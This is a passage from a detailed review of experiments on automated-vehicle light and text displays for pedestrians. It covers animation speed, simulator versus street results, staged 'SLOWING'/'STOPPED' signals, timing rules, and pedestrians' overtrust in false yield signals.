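| Slow animation (0.5 s loop) | 392 of 640 (61%) | 596 of 640 (93%) |

Across both animation speeds, braking raised the share of crossings from 53% to 89%. Slower animation raised the share by 16 percentage points when the car kept its speed and by 8 when it braked. The paper's abstract wrongly states that faster animation led to more crossings; the counts match its highlights, which state the reverse. Students also judged the car less likely to yield with fast animation (60%) than with slow animation (68%).

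Xiao and colleagues conclude that a car's motion has the most influence on pedestrians' decisions while it is braking, and that lights matter mainly when it keeps its speed. Their results for other light features support this. At constant speed, flashing lights deterred more people than sweeping ones, and large lights more than small ones. When the car braked, neither the pattern nor the size of the lights reliably affected decisions.

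The result for animation speed is harder to interpret because almost everyone crossed in front of a braking car, leaving few people for a light to influence. Fast animation increased refusals to cross proportionally more when the car was braking (from 44 to 93) than when it kept its speed (from 248 to 353).

Students also crossed more often when the car was farther away. At constant speed, they crossed in 41% of trials with the 2.5-second gap and 65% with the 5-second gap. The paper's text calls these counts refusals, but the totals add up only if they are crossings. When the car braked, the eight combinations of light features differed reliably only at the longer gap.

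The lights were on in every film, so the experiment cannot show whether a light adds anything to braking. An unsuitable animation can make braking less effective as a signal, since some students refused to cross in front of a car that was stopping. The statistical tests treated 1,280 decisions by 40 people as independent, which overstates how certain the smaller differences are. Every film also ended with the car standing 2.5 m from the viewer, even when it had kept its speed until then, so students never saw a decision to cross turn out badly.

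### Why videos, simulators and real cars disagree

The experiments that compared the same braking with and without a signal differ in more than their setting.

| Experiment | Setting | Speed before braking | What people knew about the signal | Effect of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horn and colleagues | Real automated car, raised arm | 13 km/h | Nothing | No reliable change |
| Lee and colleagues | Walk-in simulator, real steps | 40–56 km/h | Headlight flash familiar, light band new | 1.1 s sooner with headlights, 0.2 s with the band |
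| Lau and colleagues | Real van with hidden driver, real steps | 30 km/h | Meaning explained and practised | 1.0 s sooner |
| Izquierdo and colleagues | Real automated car, real steps | 30 km/h | Colours explained, but not what the car would do | Sooner with gentle braking only |
| Tian, Luo and Tan | Videos, swipes on a tablet | 50 km/h | Text in the viewers' own language | More willing to cross from 2–3 s before the stop |

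People's knowledge of the signal explains the results at least as well as the setting does. The two clearest gains in crossing time came from a signal people already knew and one researchers had just taught them, while the two weakest results came from lights that nobody had explained to them.

Whether a study uses a real car or virtual reality still has its own effect on the results, and the best evidence for this comes from *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*. Its 18 participants crossed in front of a real automated car in Alcalá and, wearing a headset, in a virtual copy of the same crosswalk, car and lights. When the car braked gently, a light that turned green led participants to cross earlier in both settings. When it braked more abruptly, the light had this effect only in the headset.

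A simulator may overstate how much a display adds. When the car had no display, people in the headset let it come closer before they crossed than they did on the real street, and they felt less safe. When the display was on, the two settings gave similar results. The headset seems to have made people doubt the car without a display more than they would outdoors, so the display had more doubt to remove.

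This is one small experiment by the same research group that ran the Alcalá field study, using the same kind of display, so the two real-street results don't independently confirm each other. The direction of the simulator error may also vary. Tian, Luo and Tan chose videos partly because earlier work had found that people in virtual reality crossed too boldly, the opposite of what happened in Alcalá. Researchers therefore can't correct simulator results by a fixed amount.

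Lee and colleagues caution that a rendered headlight does not emit light as a real one does, so people may notice it at a different distance in a simulator than on a street. This matters most when comparing kinds of light, such as headlights and a cyan band. Simulators are a better guide to how people respond to speed and time gaps, because they can repeat an approach exactly. They also allow tests that no ethics committee would approve with real cars. Each Leeds participant made 144 decisions, many of them in front of cars that did not stop.

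Videos are cheaper still and suit comparisons between many designs. They also let researchers follow a viewer's doubts second by second, which is difficult when the person is walking. They can show when viewers become convinced that a car is stopping and which light they prefer. But a wrong swipe or key press puts the viewer in no danger, so videos are weak evidence about whether anyone would step into the road.

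Tests with real cars give people real light, sound and movement and a reason to be careful, but safety rules remove many of the situations in which a display might matter. The Orbassano car never went faster than 13 km/h, and participants raised an arm instead of crossing. In Alcalá, people did cross, but even the abrupt stop was softer than the 2.24 m/s² stop calculated at the start. Hidden drivers allow faster and harder stops, although a person cannot repeat a braking pattern as exactly as a computer can. A null result with a real car therefore applies mainly to slow, predictable encounters, where a display had the least to add.

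### Where a display helps

The evidence that a display adds something to the braking itself is strongest for gentle braking. In Alcalá, people crossed earlier during gentle stops when the vehicle showed a green light, both on the street and in the headset. In Dey and colleagues' test-track study, a display made people more willing to cross during the gentle stop. People also detect slight braking poorly, and a gentle stop lasts long enough for them to notice a signal and act on it.

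A display plausibly also helps when the car's movement is ambiguous, but the evidence is thinner. It comes mainly from the films in which the car slowed early and then seemed not to be yielding after all, and those measured only willingness to cross. None of the experiments tested Baumann's case, in which a vehicle and a pedestrian are each waiting for the other, because the car was always approaching when the encounter began.

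For late or hard braking, the results depend on the measure. People said they felt safer or more willing to cross when a display accompanied an abrupt stop in Alcalá or a sharp one on video. But on the street in Alcalá they did not step out any sooner, and on Dey and colleagues' test track even stated willingness to cross did not rise. In Braunschweig, people did cross earlier when a van that braked late had a light, but the light began to pulse 0.9 s before the van started to brake and seven people set off before the braking began, so the gain came at least partly from advance notice.

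In the simulator the headlights helped most when the second car was close behind the first, but in the student videos the lights had more influence at the longer gap. The difference is probably due to when people saw the signal. In the videos the lights came on one second into the approach at either distance, before most students had decided. In the simulator they came on when the car was 38.5 m away, too late for people who had already accepted a long gap. A display can therefore affect a decision made while the car is far away only if it is visible by then. When the car is closer, a display helps people who are waiting to be sure that it will stop.

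Even where a display works, it usually saves about a second or less of crossing time. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) notes that one could argue this is too little to justify the cost. The argument is strongest for people who already judge a braking car well, and most of these experiments tested such people. The students in Xiao and colleagues' experiment were 18 to 25, the simulator participants were 19 to 34, and none of the samples included children.

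How a display communicates also limits what it can convey from far away. Viewers of the "Please Cross" films had trouble reading the text while the car was moving, and Tian, Luo and Tan suggest using different forms and content at different stages of the approach. Xiao and colleagues similarly propose a light that people can pick out at a distance, followed by words once the car is close enough for people to read them.

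## Displays that change as the vehicle slows and stops

A display can change once during the approach, from a light that people can see at a distance to words once the car is near. Some designers add more changes and tie each one to the car's braking, so that someone who looks up halfway through a stop can tell how far along it is. But pedestrians have to learn what each extra change means, so such a display is worth using only if it works better than one that comes on once and stays the same.

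### Ways to follow a slowdown

The simplest displays give one yield signal that does not change as the vehicle slows and stops. *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study with pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, used a cyan band on all four sides of the vehicle that pulsed slowly whenever the vehicle intended to yield. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* describes a better-known example, the engineering company Semcon's smiling car. A straight line on its bumper curves into a smile once the car has detected a pedestrian, decided to give way and started to slow. The smile looks the same at 40 km/h as at a standstill, so pedestrians still have to judge from the car's movement when it has stopped.

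Other displays use one signal for slowing and another for having stopped. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a cyan band glows steadily while the car cruises and sweeps inwards while it brakes. The car projects a green zebra crossing onto the road only once it has stopped completely.

The oldest evidence on a separate "stopped" signal is discouraging. Habibovic and colleagues tested four windscreen signals on nine pedestrians beside a mock zebra crossing. After a short training session, all nine understood that a slow pulse meant "I'm waiting", but several said it added nothing, and some had trouble seeing whether the light was pulsing at all. The researchers removed it before their second experiment. This result may reflect the design of that signal more than the idea of having one, because the light strip was already fully lit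 while the car was yielding and only a gentle pulse showed that it had stopped.

Designers can also make the rhythm of a light follow the car's speed. *Designing for Projection-based Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians* (Nguyen, Holländer and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that projected moving waves and green crossing lines onto the road. The researchers matched the speed of the animation to the car's speed manually, using a keyboard. A simpler version is a light strip that pulses once a second when the car begins braking and once every two seconds by the time it finishes.

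A rhythm like that conveys little detail, and most people would just see a pulsing light. If the pulse rate falls evenly over the six-second stop worked out earlier, a pedestrian sees only four complete pulses, lasting about 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6 seconds. During the first two seconds, when braking is hardest to see, the only clue in the rhythm is that the second pulse lasts about a tenth of a second longer than the first.

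In *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020), participants associated fast signals with urgency and tended to wait, while slow signals seemed calm and made them more likely to cross. A pulse that slows down therefore suits a car that is stopping, but slow animation is a hazard on a car that is not. In the student videos, it led more people to cross even when the car kept its speed. Participants in the 2020 experiments also took 440 milliseconds longer to react to slowly expanding or shrinking lights than to solid ones.

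Pulse rate also fails to distinguish the vehicle's states. In *Testing external HMI designs for automated vehicles*, Schieben, Wilbrink and colleagues summarise eight simulator studies from interACT, a European research project. Its light band pulsed at one rate for giving way and another for starting to move. In one study, 20 people rated how well each of ten signals conveyed three messages. A fast-pulsing band was among the three best signals for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving". A pedestrian who thinks the car is giving way when it is about to move could step in front of it.

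A light can show that a car is braking, rather than showing its speed or what it plans to do. Li, Pan and Xiang (2023), in *Effect of vehicle external acceleration signal light on pedestrian-vehicle interaction*, mounted a light on a car's roof and connected it to an acceleration sensor. It showed green when the car slowed, white at constant speed and red when it accelerated. On a test track, 33 people judged what the car was doing. With the light, correct answers rose from 67% to 100% for acceleration and from 76% to 97% for constant speed, but only from 94% to 97% for slowing. People already recognised slowing well without the light, so it improved their accuracy mainly when the car was not slowing, but it did help them recognise slowing more quickly.

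A light controlled by an acceleration sensor turns green whenever the car slows, whether for a pedestrian, a red traffic light or a parked van. It also has no separate colour for a stopped car. A stationary car is not accelerating, so a light that strictly followed the sensor would return to white, the colour for constant speed.

Another group of designs shows where the car will stop or how much of the stop remains. *Comparing State-of-the-Art and Emerging Augmented Reality Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (2021) describes a display for augmented-reality glasses. When the car has detected the wearer, a blue arrow appears on the road, with its tip fixed at the car's planned stopping point. A red tick shows where the car would stop if it braked at 6 m/s². In a worked example, the arrow's tip would be 40 m ahead of the car and the tick 15 m ahead at the start of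 the stop. Three seconds later, the distances would be 10 m and less than 4 m. The pedestrian could see both the planned stopping point and how much harder the car could brake.

Some displays change at fixed distances. In *A Collaborative Crowdsourcing Method for Designing External Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the designs acknowledge the pedestrian at 16 m and signal yielding at 5 m. Fixed distances are simple to program but suit only one speed. In the worked stop, a car 5 m from the pedestrian is still moving at 12 km/h, with only 1.5 seconds of the six-second stop left. A yield signal shown only at that point would come after three quarters of the braking time.

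A display that tracks the vehicle's speed may be unnecessary where vehicles always move slowly. Workshop participants in *Designing Interactions With Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios* (2024) saw little use for signals of speed, acceleration or braking in a low-speed area. They preferred a signal showing that the vehicle was in a low-speed automated mode and always aware of its surroundings.

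### What deaf and hard-of-hearing people asked for

In two online focus groups that Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues held for *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, participants asked for the display to change clearly between slowing and stopped. Six of the 12 participants were deaf or hard of hearing, and the other six were researchers, designers and accessibility specialists. The groups watched videos of six displays, discussed each one and then ranked them.

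A pulsing light bar had the best average rank (2.25), followed by text (2.50) and a pedestrian symbol (2.58). A projected stopping line came fourth (3.42) and a smile fifth (4.75). A light that pointed towards the pedestrian to show that the car had detected them came last (5.50).

One researcher in the hard-of-hearing group asked designers to "let people see that there is a difference between the two states". Participants also wanted displays that include sound, do not tell people when to cross, and combine several kinds of visual signal. With both text and light, a colour-blind person could rely on the text and a dyslexic person on the light, and one signal would remain if the other broke. Because there were 12 participants, half of them professionals, these requests are more useful as ideas for designers to test than as evidence of what pedestrians in general want.

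### Testing the change in virtual reality

Xu and colleagues then tested displays that changed when the car stopped. The 32 participants wore a headset and walked on a treadmill to cross a virtual two-lane road. Sixteen had average hearing and 16 were deaf or hard of hearing, most of whom wore the hearing aids or implants they normally use outdoors. Ten vehicles approached in the near lane at 40 to 50 km/h. Nine had a human driver, and the tenth was automated, with a round cyan light at the top of the windscreen and nobody inside. The researchers told participants that any vehicle might stop, but only the automated one did.

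There were four visual conditions:

- no signal beyond the round light that marked the car as automated;
- a cyan strip on the bumper that pulsed once a second when the car began to slow, dropped to once every two seconds, and stayed steadily lit once the car had stopped;
- the same strip with "SLOWING" and then "STOPPED" in cyan letters on the grille;
- the same strip with a standing figure while the car slowed and a walking figure once it had stopped.

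Each participant crossed twice in every condition with speech and twice in every condition without it, for 512 crossings in all. In the speech trials, the car announced "I'm deaccelerating" 1.5 seconds after it began to slow and "I'm stopped" as soon as it stopped.

| Measure (average) | No visual signal | Light strip | Strip and text | Strip and figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.78 | 4.30 | 4.25 |
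| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.27 | 1.30 | 2.12 | 2.01 |
| Usefulness (−2 to +2) | 0.45 | 1.06 | 1.51 | 1.48 |
| Seconds from start of slowing to stepping out | 7.10 | 6.36 | 6.03 | 6.09 |

All three visual signals did better than no signal in every row of the table. Adding text or a figure to the strip further raised trust, perceived safety and usefulness, but did not reliably make people step out sooner than the strip alone. Ratings of how easy each condition was to understand did not differ reliably, and a pupil-based measure of mental effort showed no clear differences either.

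The time saved, between 0.7 and 1.1 seconds, is similar to the gains in the earlier experiments, but it is less clear when people saved it. Xu and colleagues also counted how often participants stepped into the road before the car had fully stopped. This count differed slightly across the visual conditions overall, but no two conditions differed reliably. Much of the gain may therefore have come from people who waited for the car to stop and then hesitated less. If so, the "stopped" signal would explain much of the time saved, although the count may also be too crude to detect a modest rise in early crossings.

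Eye tracking showed that people needed to look at the car for less time when it had text or a figure. From the moment the car was 20 m away until they stepped out, they looked at it for 4.7 seconds without a visual signal, 3.8 seconds with text and 3.7 seconds with a figure. They tended to look at the light while the car was far away and at the text or figure as it came closer.

Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants looked at the car for 5.0 seconds on average, and hearing participants for 3.3 seconds. Xu and colleagues suspect the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were more cautious, since people who cannot rely on hearing have to check more with their eyes. The difference may also be due to age, as the deaf and hard-of-hearing group averaged 46 years and the hearing group 26.

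With speech, trust rose from 3.74 to 4.08 and perceived safety from 1.17 to 1.68, but the time people took to step out did not reliably change. Nineteen participants preferred having speech and 13 preferred not having it. All the hearing participants could hear the messages, but only nine of the 16 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants said they could. None of the four who used sign language could make out the words, although two noticed a sound. One of the two who did not notice a sound heard the message when the researchers replayed it afterwards through a headset, so that participant may have missed it earlier because they were concentrating on crossing.

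In interviews, 22 of the 32 participants said they relied mainly on the visual signals, and three mainly on the car's movement. All of them had noticed the displays change, and 19 valued the change from slowing to stopped. Text received the most praise (30 people), although some pointed out that it is hard to read from far away and that English is not every deaf person's first language. Fourteen found the figures unclear, especially the standing one, and seven took the walking figure as advice to cross, which the researchers had tried not to give. Several disliked the word "deaccelerating". Participants also asked for the same wording in speech and text.

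Xu and colleagues recommend displaying both the slowing and the stop, starting with a light and text. The interviews support that recommendation, but the comparison between conditions cannot support it, because every visual signal in the experiment changed when the car stopped and there was no unchanging pulse for comparison. The extra second might have come from the change, the text or just a light coming on.

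The automated car also stopped every time, and no other vehicle did. Participants could learn that a light on the bumper always meant a stop, which might not be true in real traffic. They could also learn that a car with a cyan light at the top of its windscreen and nobody inside would stop even when its bumper light was off, which would tend to make the bumper display look less useful than it is.

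### A plain pulse against a progress bar

An earlier video experiment, reported in *Distance-based eHMIs for the Interaction between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* (Dey, Holländer and colleagues, 2020), did include the unchanging pulse. Viewers saw a car approach at 50 km/h, begin to brake 45 m away, and stop 5 m short of them. It braked at 2.4 m/s², close to the rate in the worked stop. The researchers filmed a real car with a hidden driver and added the displays afterwards.

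One of the four versions had no display. In the second, a turquoise bar on the bumper pulsed at a constant rate from when the car was 60 m away. The other two added a windscreen display to the bar when the car was 25 m away. One showed a tracker, a patch of light that followed the pedestrian's position. The other showed a progress bar that spread outwards from the middle and filled the windscreen as the car came to rest. The researchers chose 25 m because earlier work had found that pedestrians shift their gaze from the bumper to the windscreen at about that distance. They explained each display to viewers beforehand. Viewers moved a slider to show how willing they were to cross, and the slider data from 24 people were usable.

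Viewers were more willing to cross with any of the displays than with none. The tracker did best, and did better than the plain pulse from 5.5 to 1.5 seconds before the car stopped. The progress bar did better than the plain pulse only at one second before the car stopped.

This weakens the case for a display that closely follows the slowdown. The extra stage that clearly helped showed whom the car had detected, while the one that tracked the braking added almost nothing until the braking was nearly over. Viewers said they could not tell from a half-filled windscreen where or when the car would stop. Dey, Holländer and colleagues suggest that a mark projected on the road might work better, which would be more like the blue arrow in the augmented-reality glasses.

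Viewers still ranked both windscreen displays above the plain pulse, with 13 of 25 preferring the progress bar and 12 the tracker. Some had doubts about the tracker on a busy street, where they would not know whether the light was meant for them or someone else. Scepticism about this kind of display may also explain why a similar one came last in the focus groups, although those participants had only watched a short film of it and had not used it to make a decision.

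The tracker's advantage began 5.5 seconds before the stop, which is puzzling because the windscreen display would have come on only about four seconds before the stop if the car had braked steadily. The filmed car may have braked less evenly than the stated rate implies. Or viewers may have trusted the pulse more when they knew the tracker would follow, since they saw the films for each display in a block. Every session also began with the films without a display, so practice may account for part of the gain over having no display.

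In a control film, the car slowed from 50 to 20 km/h and then drove on. Without a display, viewers became more willing to cross as the car slowed, then abruptly less willing when it kept coming. With a bumper bar that glowed steadily to show that the car was not yielding, they were less willing to cross than without the display, starting four seconds before the car reached them. The steady light corrected the mistaken belief that the braking car was yielding, which a signal driven only by the brakes would have encouraged.

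### A red figure, an amber hand and a green figure

Older pedestrians may need a separate message for each stage more than younger ones do, because some misjudge how a car is braking. Bellet, Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, compared 20 people whose average age was 25 with 20 whose average age was 68. Participants wore a headset, stood on a virtual pavement, watched an automated car stop for them and rated how safe its braking seemed, from 0 to 100. They also rated the same stops as passengers in a driving simulator.

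The car braked in four ways: evenly, hard then gently, gently then hard, or in an emergency stop over 8 m. It stopped either 5 m or 2 m from the pedestrian. From the pavement, the older group rated the emergency stop that ended 5 m away at 67, and the younger group rated it at 51. As passengers, the older group rated the same stop 36 points lower than from the pavement. They evidently recognised harsh braking when they felt it but had trouble seeing it from outside.

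The display showed a red figure while the car was driving. As the car slowed, a black hand on an amber square replaced the figure, and lamps projected a blinking amber crosswalk onto the road. Once the car had stopped, the grille showed a green figure and the French words for "Please Cross", and a green crosswalk gradually appeared. The amber stage separates "this car is stopping for you" from "you can go now", so a pedestrian who obeys it does not need to judge the braking.

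With the display, the two groups' ratings of the emergency stop that ended 5 m away no longer differed reliably. The gap narrowed from 15 points to 10 for the stop that ended 2 m away. The older group's acceptance of automated cars, from a pedestrian's point of view, rose from 56 to 93 out of 100. Bellet and colleagues conclude that the display helps older people recognise dangerous braking.

That goes further than the evidence. The gap between the groups would also narrow if the younger people became more generous in their ratings. Everyone rated the stops without the display first and with it second, so familiarity may have contributed too. Nobody crossed the road. The design combined colours, symbols, text and projections, so the experiment cannot show that the separate stages made the difference. The green stage tells pedestrians to cross, which is risky when another car is coming.

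### Rules for one stop

A designer who wants separate messages must decide exactly when each one turns on and off. In the worked example, the car brakes from 48 km/h and stops after 6 seconds, 2.5 m short of the pedestrian. It could show "SLOWING", "STOPPED" and a signal that it is about to move. If a plain steady light covers ordinary driving, these three messages are enough, and three is the most that the ISO documents advise. The thresholds below are illustrative and would need testing on real vehicles.

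| Signal | Comes on when | Goes off when | In the worked stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady light | The car is driving and is not yielding | The car begins to yield | Until braking starts |
| "SLOWING" | The car has decided to stop for someone and has been braking for 0.2 s | The car has stopped, or its plan changes | From 0.2 s, at 47 km/h |
| "STOPPED" | Speed has been zero for 0.3 s, the brakes are holding, and the car will wait until the person has left its lane | The car prepares to move | From 6.3 s |
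| About to move | The lane ahead is clear and the car intends to go | The car is driving normally | At least 2 s before the wheels turn |

The car should show "SLOWING" only when it has decided to yield and is braking. If the decision alone triggered the message, pedestrians would see it before they could check it against the car's movement. If braking alone triggered it, it would also appear when the car slowed for a queue or a bend. This would often mislead people, since more than half of the vehicles at the Leeds junction slowed for other traffic. *Hello, is it me you're stopping for* tested this ambiguity with cars that slowed either for the pedestrian or for traffic ahead.

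"STOPPED" must appear only once the car is at zero speed. Five seconds after braking starts in the worked stop, the car looks almost stationary from the kerb but is still rolling at 8 km/h, with 1 m to go. Showing the message at 5 km/h, about walking pace, would gain 0.6 seconds. But if the car then released its brakes and rolled on, it would reach the pedestrian's path, 2.9 m away, in 2.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to cross a 3.5 m lane, so they could still be in front of the car when it arrived. The extra 0.3 seconds at zero speed guards against faulty readings, because wheel-speed sensors are often unreliable when the wheels are barely turning.

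A car should show a pedestrian "STOPPED" only if it plans to stay still until that person is out of its lane. A car in a queue may stand still for one second and then roll forward, and the message would then be accurate but would mislead a pedestrian who took it as a promise to wait.

A display that depended on speed alone would also flicker in stop-and-go traffic, running through all its messages every few seconds as the car moved up one length at a time. If the messages appear only when the car has decided to yield, the display stays steady when nobody is trying to cross. When somebody is, the designer can set different thresholds for switching a message on and off, as a thermostat does. For instance, after a stop, "SLOWING" might stay off until the car has gone faster than 10 km/h. Pedestrians would lose little, because braking to a halt from that speed takes only about 1.2 seconds, hardly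 enough time to read the word before "STOPPED" replaces it.

Another common way to prevent flicker is to show every message for a minimum time. This is dangerous for "STOPPED", because the word could stay lit after the car starts moving. A message that may encourage someone to step out can safely come on late, but it has to go off before the car moves. A spoken message is harder to manage because the car cannot take back "I'm stopped" after playing it.

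A car can abandon a planned stop while it is still slowing. Habibovic and colleagues allowed their vehicle to cancel its yield signal if, for example, the pedestrian turned and walked away from the crossing. Suppose this happens two seconds into the stop in the worked example, when the car is doing 32 km/h and is 20 m from the crossing path. If the car changed its display and released the brakes at the same moment, and the pedestrian turned back and stepped out 1.5 seconds later, the car would be about 7 m away and would need nearly all of that distance for an emergency stop at 6 m/s².

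Changing the display first and braking for another 1.5 seconds is much safer. The car would then be travelling at 20 km/h about 9 m from the crossing path and could stop in less than 3 m. People in the Leeds simulator took between half a second and a second to notice a new light, so pedestrians would also have some time to react. If the plan changes later than this, or the pedestrian has already left the kerb, the car should finish the stop. Driving on would save too little time to justify surprising someone who has just read "SLOWING".

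The car also needs a visible way to withdraw the message. If the display went dark, pedestrians could not tell whether the car had changed its plan or the display had failed. Returning to the steady light used in ordinary driving is clearer, and the film of the car that slowed to 20 km/h suggests that people can understand a steady light even while the car is braking. But the researchers had explained the light to those viewers, and it was steady from the start, so the viewers never saw a pulsing bar turn steady again partway through a stop, after they had begun to rely on it.

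## Signal timing, trust and signals that prove wrong

Under the rules above, a car turns on "SLOWING" 0.2 s after it starts to brake. A car that signalled one second before braking would warn pedestrians 1.2 s earlier.

However, the first two seconds of braking are hard to see, so a pedestrian who wants to confirm an early signal has to watch for about three seconds. By then the car is about 20 m away, and the pedestrian has lost much of the time the signal could have saved. People who act on the signal without checking save the most time, but they are also the ones at risk when it is wrong.

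### How much time an early signal gains

De Clercq and colleagues (2019) varied when the signal came on in a virtual-reality experiment. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* later used the experiment's five display conditions as test cases. Twenty-eight people, with an average age of 25, wore a headset and stood beside a virtual two-lane road. They held down a button while they felt safe to cross. Cars came round a corner at 50 km/h, and one in every seven or eight yielded. Each yielding car began braking 35 m from the participant, at 3.5 m/s², and stopped 7.5 m short of them four seconds later.

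The cars had no display or one of four: a lamp that changed from green to cyan, a moving bar of light, a smile, or the word "WALK". On yielding cars, the display changed when the car was 50, 35 or 20 m away. The table gives the share of time people felt safe, from when the car was 50 m away until it drove off again 8.4 s later.

| When the display changed | Share of time people felt safe | Gain over no display |
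|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s before braking (50 m away) | 79% | 1.2 s |
| As braking began (35 m away) | 76% | 0.9 s |
| 1.3 s after braking began (20 m away) | 70% | 0.4 s |
| No display | 65% | |

Early signals made the most difference to how safe participants felt while the car was close but still moving. When it was 20 m away and travelling at 34 km/h, between 11 and 20 of the 28 participants felt safe if the display had changed before or at the start of braking. Between one and five felt safe if there was no display or if it changed only when the car was 20 m away. These figures combine the four displays, which did about equally well over the whole experiment.

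These people were right to feel safe because the displays were never wrong. A car that did not yield never showed the yielding signal, and people felt as safe in front of it as in front of a car with no display. They also stayed on the kerb and pressed a button. The experiment measures the benefit of an early signal in the best case, when the signal is perfectly reliable.

### When the light came on and the car kept going

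Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what happens when a signal is wrong. Sixty students and university employees aged 18 to 35 each tried 50 times to cross a virtual single-lane road, 4.2 m wide, in the walk-in simulator at Leeds. One automated car at a time came round a blind corner at 48 km/h. When it yielded, it braked from 43 or 33 m away, at the same rates as the two stops described at the start, and stopped 3 m short of the participant.

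A thick white band of light around the top of the car and its grille pulsed to show that the car was yielding. People in pilot tests had overlooked the band, so the researchers made it brighter to study misuse rather than visibility. The light came on one second before braking began for half the participants and one second after braking began for the other half.

Participants read beforehand that a lit band meant the car was yielding, and that an unlit car might or might not yield. The researchers asked them to decide whether to cross based on how the car behaved. The trials came in four blocks of twelve. In each block, six cars yielded with the light on, two yielded without it, and four drove past unlit. After the third and fourth blocks, there was one trial each in which the light came on when the car was 38 m away but the car kept its speed. Before the first of these trials, each person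 had seen 18 correct signals, plus one in practice.

In the ordinary trials, people stepped out sooner, trusted a yielding car more and felt less at risk when the car was lit than when it was unlit. The early-onset group stepped out sooner than the late-onset group, so de Clercq's result also holds when people walk.

In the first false-signal trial, 19 of the 53 participants analysed (36%) were on the road as the car passed: ten of the 28 in the early-onset group and nine of the 25 in the late-onset group. Some were more than a metre into the lane, far enough for the car to hit them. The participants had already had 636 encounters between them with unlit cars that did not yield, and someone was on the road as the car passed in only about four of these. Ordinary carelessness therefore explains very little of the 36%.

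The second false signal came 13 trials later. This time none of the 28 early-onset participants were on the road, but five of the 25 late-onset participants were. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early-onset group to be misled more easily. They suggest that this group learned from the first failure to wait and see whether the car slowed, which an early signal leaves time for. People who waited to check a late signal would have lost most of its benefit. Both groups, however, stepped out later after the first failure than before it, and the researchers say the difference in the second trial needs replicating.

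These figures exclude seven participants who were on the road, or already across it, in more than six of the 18 trials in which the car did not yield. Several had walked in front of almost every car, so excluding them is reasonable. But the 18 trials included the two with false signals, so crossing in those counted towards exclusion. One early-onset participant had a count of seven and may have been excluded only because of the false signals. The share for the full sample would be 43% if all seven were on the road in the first false-signal trial and 32% if none were, and the main result holds in both cases.

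The comparison between early and late onset is weaker, partly because the light came on at 38 m for both groups in the false trials, a distance neither group was used to. Calculated from the braking points, the early-onset group had always seen it come on at about 56 or 46 m, and the late-onset group at about 31 or 21 m. A car that does not brake covers 38 m in 2.8 s, which is less than the 3.0 s needed to walk across the lane. A false signal from a vehicle using the early timing would come 3.5 to 4.2 s before the car arrived, so some people who set off at once would get across, and those who hesitated first would be in more danger. The groups were also small, and the first trial is compatible with a true difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction.

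An earlier experiment seems to contradict the Leeds result. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), 18 people aged 18 to 80 wore a headset and decided whether to step in front of a car approaching at 30 km/h. The car showed a green walking figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it was not. Nine of the participants saw a wrong display in the ninth of twelve trials, and none of them stepped out.

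However, the researchers alternated between two errors, showing some people the green figure on a car that drove on and others the hand on a car that stopped. Only four or five people therefore faced the dangerous error. If each of them had been as likely to step out as the people in Leeds, there would still have been a chance of roughly one in six to one in nine that all of them stayed on the kerb. Those who saw the hand kept waiting after the car had stopped, so they too followed the display instead of the car, though this did them no harm.

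### A reasonable belief and an unreasonable risk

The people who stepped out in Leeds had good grounds for expecting the car to stop. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of how confident they could reasonably be. If someone starts with no idea how reliable a signal is and then sees it prove right *n* times out of *n*, the rule puts the chance that it will be right next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 18 truthful signals, that is 19/20, or 95%.

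The light was right in 24 of 26 trials (92%) over the whole session, so someone who believed it to be 95% reliable was close to the truth. The researchers' explanation of the light also gave participants a reason to think it was even more reliable. Participants' mistake was mostly deciding not to check a signal that was probably right, when they would be standing in front of a car travelling at 48 km/h if it was wrong.

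Suppose a pedestrian saves one second by stepping out at once, without checking. If the signal is right at 19 of 20 crossings, the pedestrian saves 19 seconds and steps in front of a moving car once. That is worthwhile only if being hit is no worse than a 19-second wait. If being hit is as bad as losing ten years, or about 315 million seconds, the signal would have to be wrong less than once in 315 million times for stepping out without checking to be worthwhile. By the rule of succession, a pedestrian who saw 20 correct signals a day would need about 43,000 years to be that confident. If emergency braking prevented 99 out of 100 collisions, it would still take over 400 years.

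A pedestrian who knows almost exactly how often a signal is right should still not cross on the signal alone, because they lose little by watching the car for another second or two. The usual definition of trust calibration, matching reliance to reliability, leaves out how serious a mistake would be and how easy it is to check.

By the same reasoning, the 36% may not apply to real streets. A virtual car cannot hurt anyone, so the people in Leeds had less reason to check than they would have on a road. They still took the false signals seriously. Average ratings of the risk in those trials were between 7.8 and 8.9 out of 10, and trust fell to around 2.

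### Slowing, but not for the pedestrian

Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that their false signal need not represent a broken light. A car signalling that it will stop for another pedestrian farther down the road would look much the same to someone at the kerb. A signal can also mislead when the car is doing what the signal seems to show.

Lee and colleagues studied this problem in *Hello, is it me you're stopping for*. Thirty participants wearing headsets stood at a single-lane road, with two cars waiting at a red traffic light 34 m to their left. Two more cars came from the right at 48 km/h, three seconds apart, and participants could cross between them. The first drove past and joined the queue. As it passed, the second began to brake 40 m away, either to stop 3 m short of the participant or to join the queue.

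Depending on the version, the second car gave no signal, flashed its headlights three times, or pulsed a cyan light band. The signal came on whenever the car started braking, whatever the reason, and the researchers did not explain what it meant. The car yielded in 24 of the 30 trials for each version. One sentence in the paper reverses these proportions, but only this split fits the data.

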